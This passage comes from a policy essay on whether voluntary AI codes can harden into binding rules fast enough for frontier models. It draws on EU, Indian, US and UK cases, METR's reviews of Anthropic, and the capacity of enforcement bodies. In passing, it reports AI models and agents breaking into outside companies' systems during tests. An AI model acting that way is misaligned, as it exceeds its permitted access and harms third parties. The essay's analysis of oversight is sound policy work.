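India offers less evidence of regulatory capture. Industry probably welcomed the end of the permission demand and of the 10% label, but WITNESS, which has no stake in the platforms' profits, also welcomed the label's removal. The larger risk in India is that the ministry will use platforms to control speech, especially if Draft Rule 3(4) makes its advisories binding.

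Outsiders cannot apply the standard when governments and companies negotiate in secret. The Trump administration has not published the terms of its 2026 framework for giving officials early access to new models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies weakened them. The EU code looks more suspect than the framework largely because its drafts are public.

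## Whether soft rules can harden in time for frontier AI

Even a code that no company has captured can become binding too late. The risk is greatest with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, because developers replace those models so quickly. A government that starts with advisories, codes or pledges and makes them binding later is relying on five premises:

1. Regulators learn enough while the rules are voluntary to write better binding ones.
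2. Companies behave acceptably in the meantime.
3. A statute exists to which officials can attach the rules.
4. Officials can make the rules binding faster than the danger grows.
5. The authority can enforce the rules once they bind.

Whether a government legislates straight away or starts with soft rules, it has to get binding rules in place before the danger arrives and then enforce them. Starting with soft rules also depends on the government learning from them and companies behaving well in the meantime. If both fall short, the government has lost time and gained little.

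### What regulators learn

Officials learn from voluntary rules. India's IT ministry left the permission requirement in its March 2024 advisory out of its 2026 rules after start-ups protested. The EU's AI Office supervised model providers cooperatively for a year. It sent its first formal questions in August 2026, and according to Mätzler they were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

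But regulators mostly learn what companies choose to show them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the research group METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version understated how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

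METR (2026) had found similar problems with the February edition, in which Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Specialists have also misjudged the pace of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. A detailed statute drafted in 2025 might have been just as wrong, which is a reason to favor rules that officials can adjust and to doubt that another year of voluntary talks would settle much.

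### How companies behave in the meantime

Companies have kept some of their promises and narrowed or dropped others. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the safety chapter of the EU code when their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google, another signatory, said in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The companies disclosed these accidents. A binding rule might not have prevented them, but it could have given officials a clear right to demand changes afterwards.

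Competition also makes a promise to slow down hard to keep without a rule that covers everyone. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Less than two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most of METR's evidence predates the essay, so Amodei may well have been sincere.

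### Where there is a statute

The EU has the AI Act, California has SB 53, and India's ministry can make rules under the IT Act. The United States, where most leading developers are based, has no federal statute that sets safety duties for frontier models. Federal officials can still use older laws to get information. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

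Even the EU's statute, the AI Act, may not cover the most important activity. Lawyers already dispute whether it covers the summer's break-ins, which happened during tests. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

If a developer uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research and the model never leaves the company, the AI Office would have no case unless something got out, according to the official. Much of the acceleration that METR describes comes from this kind of internal use.

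### How long it takes

The table gives the delays in the main cases. Its last two columns show how much progress each delay would allow at today's pace.

| Case | From | To | Delay | Equivalent at 2 times the earlier pace | Equivalent at 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI code | Publication, July 2025 | First formal requests, August 2026 | 13 months | 26 months | 18 months |
| India | Advisory, December 2023 | Rules in force, February 2026 | 26 months | 52 months | 36 months |
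| US promises | White House, July 2023 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 29 months | 58 months | 41 months |
| AI Act, from scratch | Proposal, April 2021 | Model duties apply, August 2025 | 51 months | 102 months | 71 months |
| EU disinformation code | First signed, October 2018 | Benchmark, July 2025 | 81 months | 162 months | 113 months |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a 26-month delay allows as much progress as 52 months did before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

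The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The estimate covers tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Most importantly, it measures capability, and danger may not grow at the same rate.

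Still, even the shortest delay is longer than the year Anthropic took to make two years' progress. The pace may also increase further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

Taken alone, the 13-month figure for the EU code understates how long hardening took, because the code had a statute behind it. The first formal request came 64 months after the Commission proposed that statute. The 51-month figure for the AI Act somewhat overstates the time, since legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after the 2021 proposal.

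Most of the delay comes before anyone drafts a rule, and governments can evidently move quickly once they have decided to act. India's ministry took four months to turn its October 2025 draft into rules in force. California passed its law and brought it into force within 15 months of the governor's veto of a stricter one. President Biden's executive order made some of the companies' promises binding about three months after they made them. The order was the quickest of these measures but also the easiest to undo, and it has since been revoked.

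### Whether the authority can enforce

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph.

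METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The AI Office's 38 safety staff could in theory run 15 such studies at once, which might be enough for the handful of companies with the most capable models. But the staff have other work, and Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its staff on those few companies, and that its first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

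The EU's experience with platforms suggests that penalties will be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, and first fined the company two years later. If it opened a case against an AI developer in January 2027 and took as long, it would reach a decision in early 2029. It can order a developer to reduce a risk without waiting for a fine, but has never used that power. Fines also carry a political risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

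### Oversight by invitation

For now, the most detailed outside checks on frontier developers depend on the developers' consent. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it internal data on training and benchmarks, and let it interview about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used free computing credits from Anthropic. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's findings before publication. METR could disclose that the company had used this right, and reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could accelerate other developers. This is a reasonable motive for keeping the evidence from the public, since publishing ways to speed up progress could make the problem worse. It doesn't justify withholding the full version from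 a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile such arrangements can be. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company brought in METR to investigate how. METR published its findings in late August. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

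OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports. The company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

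OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If the company is right, its staff still needed clear terms for dealing with an outside evaluator. If the researchers are right, an evaluator may lose its best sources whenever a company dislikes where the questions lead. Either way, OpenAI alone set the terms. California's whistleblower rules would probably not have helped, because they protect employees who go to the authorities or their own managers, not those who talk to an outside evaluator like METR.

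Amodei and Altman both say they support giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The EU code asks its signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office can send in its own experts. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler. The US federal government has no comparable power to inspect a model.

### Soft first or binding first

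In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston and Adam Thierer argued for starting with soft law because technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write formal rules, a difficulty known as the pacing problem. They also argued that soft law had already become the main way of governing new technologies in the United States. They acknowledged that it can leave officials less accountable, but thought it the most workable way to keep up.

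People who want binding rules first also point to this mismatch in speed, arguing that if a law takes years, work on it should begin before the danger is obvious. The Senate bill for an AI safety board, which Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026, would set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer $7.5 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

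The two camps disagree about whether a bad early rule or a missing rule is harder to correct. Recent history weakens the argument that early rules become entrenched. Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature, Colorado replaced its AI act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. But these rules were all new and had powerful opponents, so an older rule with an agency built around it might be harder to change.

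Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer are more convincing about the limits of current knowledge. Nobody yet knows how to write a good legal limit on the risk from a model that can speed up AI research, and a wrong number in a statute could be useless or harmful. A duty to report incidents or admit inspectors requires much less foresight, and it would give regulators the knowledge they are supposed to gain before rules become binding. A legislature could therefore make these duties binding now and leave safety standards in a code until it knows more. Developers would object that inspectors might leak their secrets, which is a reason to limit who sees the evidence.

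### Britain's choice

Britain is about to try soft rules first. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The governing Labour Party had promised binding regulation for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto.

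There are good reasons for this order. Most of the developers are abroad, and a British law that other countries ignored might achieve little. The timing may also be good, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement, as Uuk reports. But the EU is negotiating with a statute already in force. Britain has no general law on frontier models that it could attach the compact to, and its AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, relies on developers' cooperation.

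The other problem is how long legislation takes. The Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful content, took three years from its introduction in Parliament in March 2022 to its first enforceable safety duties in March 2025. If ministers waited until the G20 presidency ended and introduced a bill in January 2028, its duties would begin in early 2031 at the same pace. A short bill covering a few developers could move much faster, and the government could draft it while the talks continue.

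### Expiry dates, triggers and fallback rules

Governments that begin with a voluntary advisory can take steps to keep it from staying in place indefinitely. For example, they can set an expiry date, so that the advisory lapses unless officials turn it into a rule by then. If India's March 2024 letter had carried a one-year limit, the ministry would have had to propose its labelling rule for public consultation by March 2025 or drop the request. It actually published a draft in October 2025. Expiry dates suit advisories about speech, where an indefinite informal demand does the most harm. They work poorly for evaluators' access to models, because evaluators would lose that access if the text lapsed. Officials can also get around an expiry date by reissuing the text.

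A fallback provision imposes a default rule, or lets officials write one, if industry does not produce an adequate text in time. The AI Act included one for the general-purpose AI code, which appeared 23 days before the Commission could have imposed its own rules. A fallback is most useful when officials have already drafted the rule, so that companies know what they will face if they stall.

An automatic trigger starts a duty when a particular event occurs. For example, a law could require a developer whose model breaks into an outside system to admit a government evaluator within 30 days. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, so under such a law an evaluator would have arrived by the end of August. The EU formally demanded information from the company on 9 October.

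A trigger's weakness is that someone has to decide whether the event has happened. METR and Anthropic could look at the same models and disagree about whether the models had crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is a rough guide to danger, and regulators currently depend on developers to report it. A break-in is easier to recognise than a capability, but a duty that starts with an incident gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about it. The law would need to penalise concealment and protect employees who report it, including those who talk to an outside evaluator.
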